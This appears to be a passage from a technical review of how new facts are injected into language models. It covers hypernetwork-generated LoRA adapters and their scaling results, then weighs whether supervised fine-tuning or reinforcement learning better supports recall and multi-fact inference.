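A hypernetwork is a network that produces weights for another network. In *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, a hypernetwork takes a few facts as input and generates a LoRA adapter for a model whose own weights stay fixed. The researchers trained it on 1.25 million questions built from Wikidata, each requiring the model to follow one to four links.

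On reworded questions from subject areas left out of training, doubling the size of the model receiving the adapter reduced the average error on the answers (the loss) by about 7% with the hypernetwork, 6% with LoRA fine-tuning and 5% with full fine-tuning. On questions like those in training, the loss fell slightly faster as the model grew with both kinds of fine-tuning than with the hypernetwork.

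These figures describe rates of improvement, and a lower loss does not always mean more right answers. The test facts did not appear in training, so the results do not measure how well a model retains injected facts. It is also unclear where the model gets the test facts. The researchers say that it has no access to the collection of facts during testing, but they also describe the adapters as depending on facts supplied at that point. Size is another obstacle, because the largest hypernetwork they used with a 1.5-billion-weight model had about 2.5 billion weights of its own.

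### Is supervised training really the problem?

*From Memorization to Absorption* concludes that supervised training produces brittle memories regardless of the data. However, O'Neill and colleagues found that supervised training on varied examples taught models to apply new facts fairly well. Both studies used Qwen3-4B, so model size cannot explain the disagreement.

Better training questions might improve both recall and inference. GRIN's second stage favours coverage over quality, and the GRIN paper accepts that some questions may be too noisy for supervised training but still useful for reinforcement learning. Its supervised comparison used these same questions and scored only 27.6% on single facts, about half of Self-Tuning's score, so it was a weak version of supervised training even for recall. O'Neill and colleagues instead gave the model 24 varied examples about one fact at a time.

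The tests also differed in how many new facts a question required. Most of O'Neill and colleagues' questions combined one new fact with something the model already knew, such as the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Many of BLANK's inference questions combine two new facts, such as a year of birth and a year of appointment. O'Neill and colleagues' model also did poorly on questions that required two new facts.

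The two sets of results therefore conflict less than they seem to. Supervised training on good, varied examples can teach a model to recall a fact and use it with older knowledge. It is much less reliable when a question depends on several new facts. GRIN's results suggest that reinforcement learning can help with such questions, but the comparison does not show how much of GRIN's advantage would remain if the supervised version had cleaner questions.
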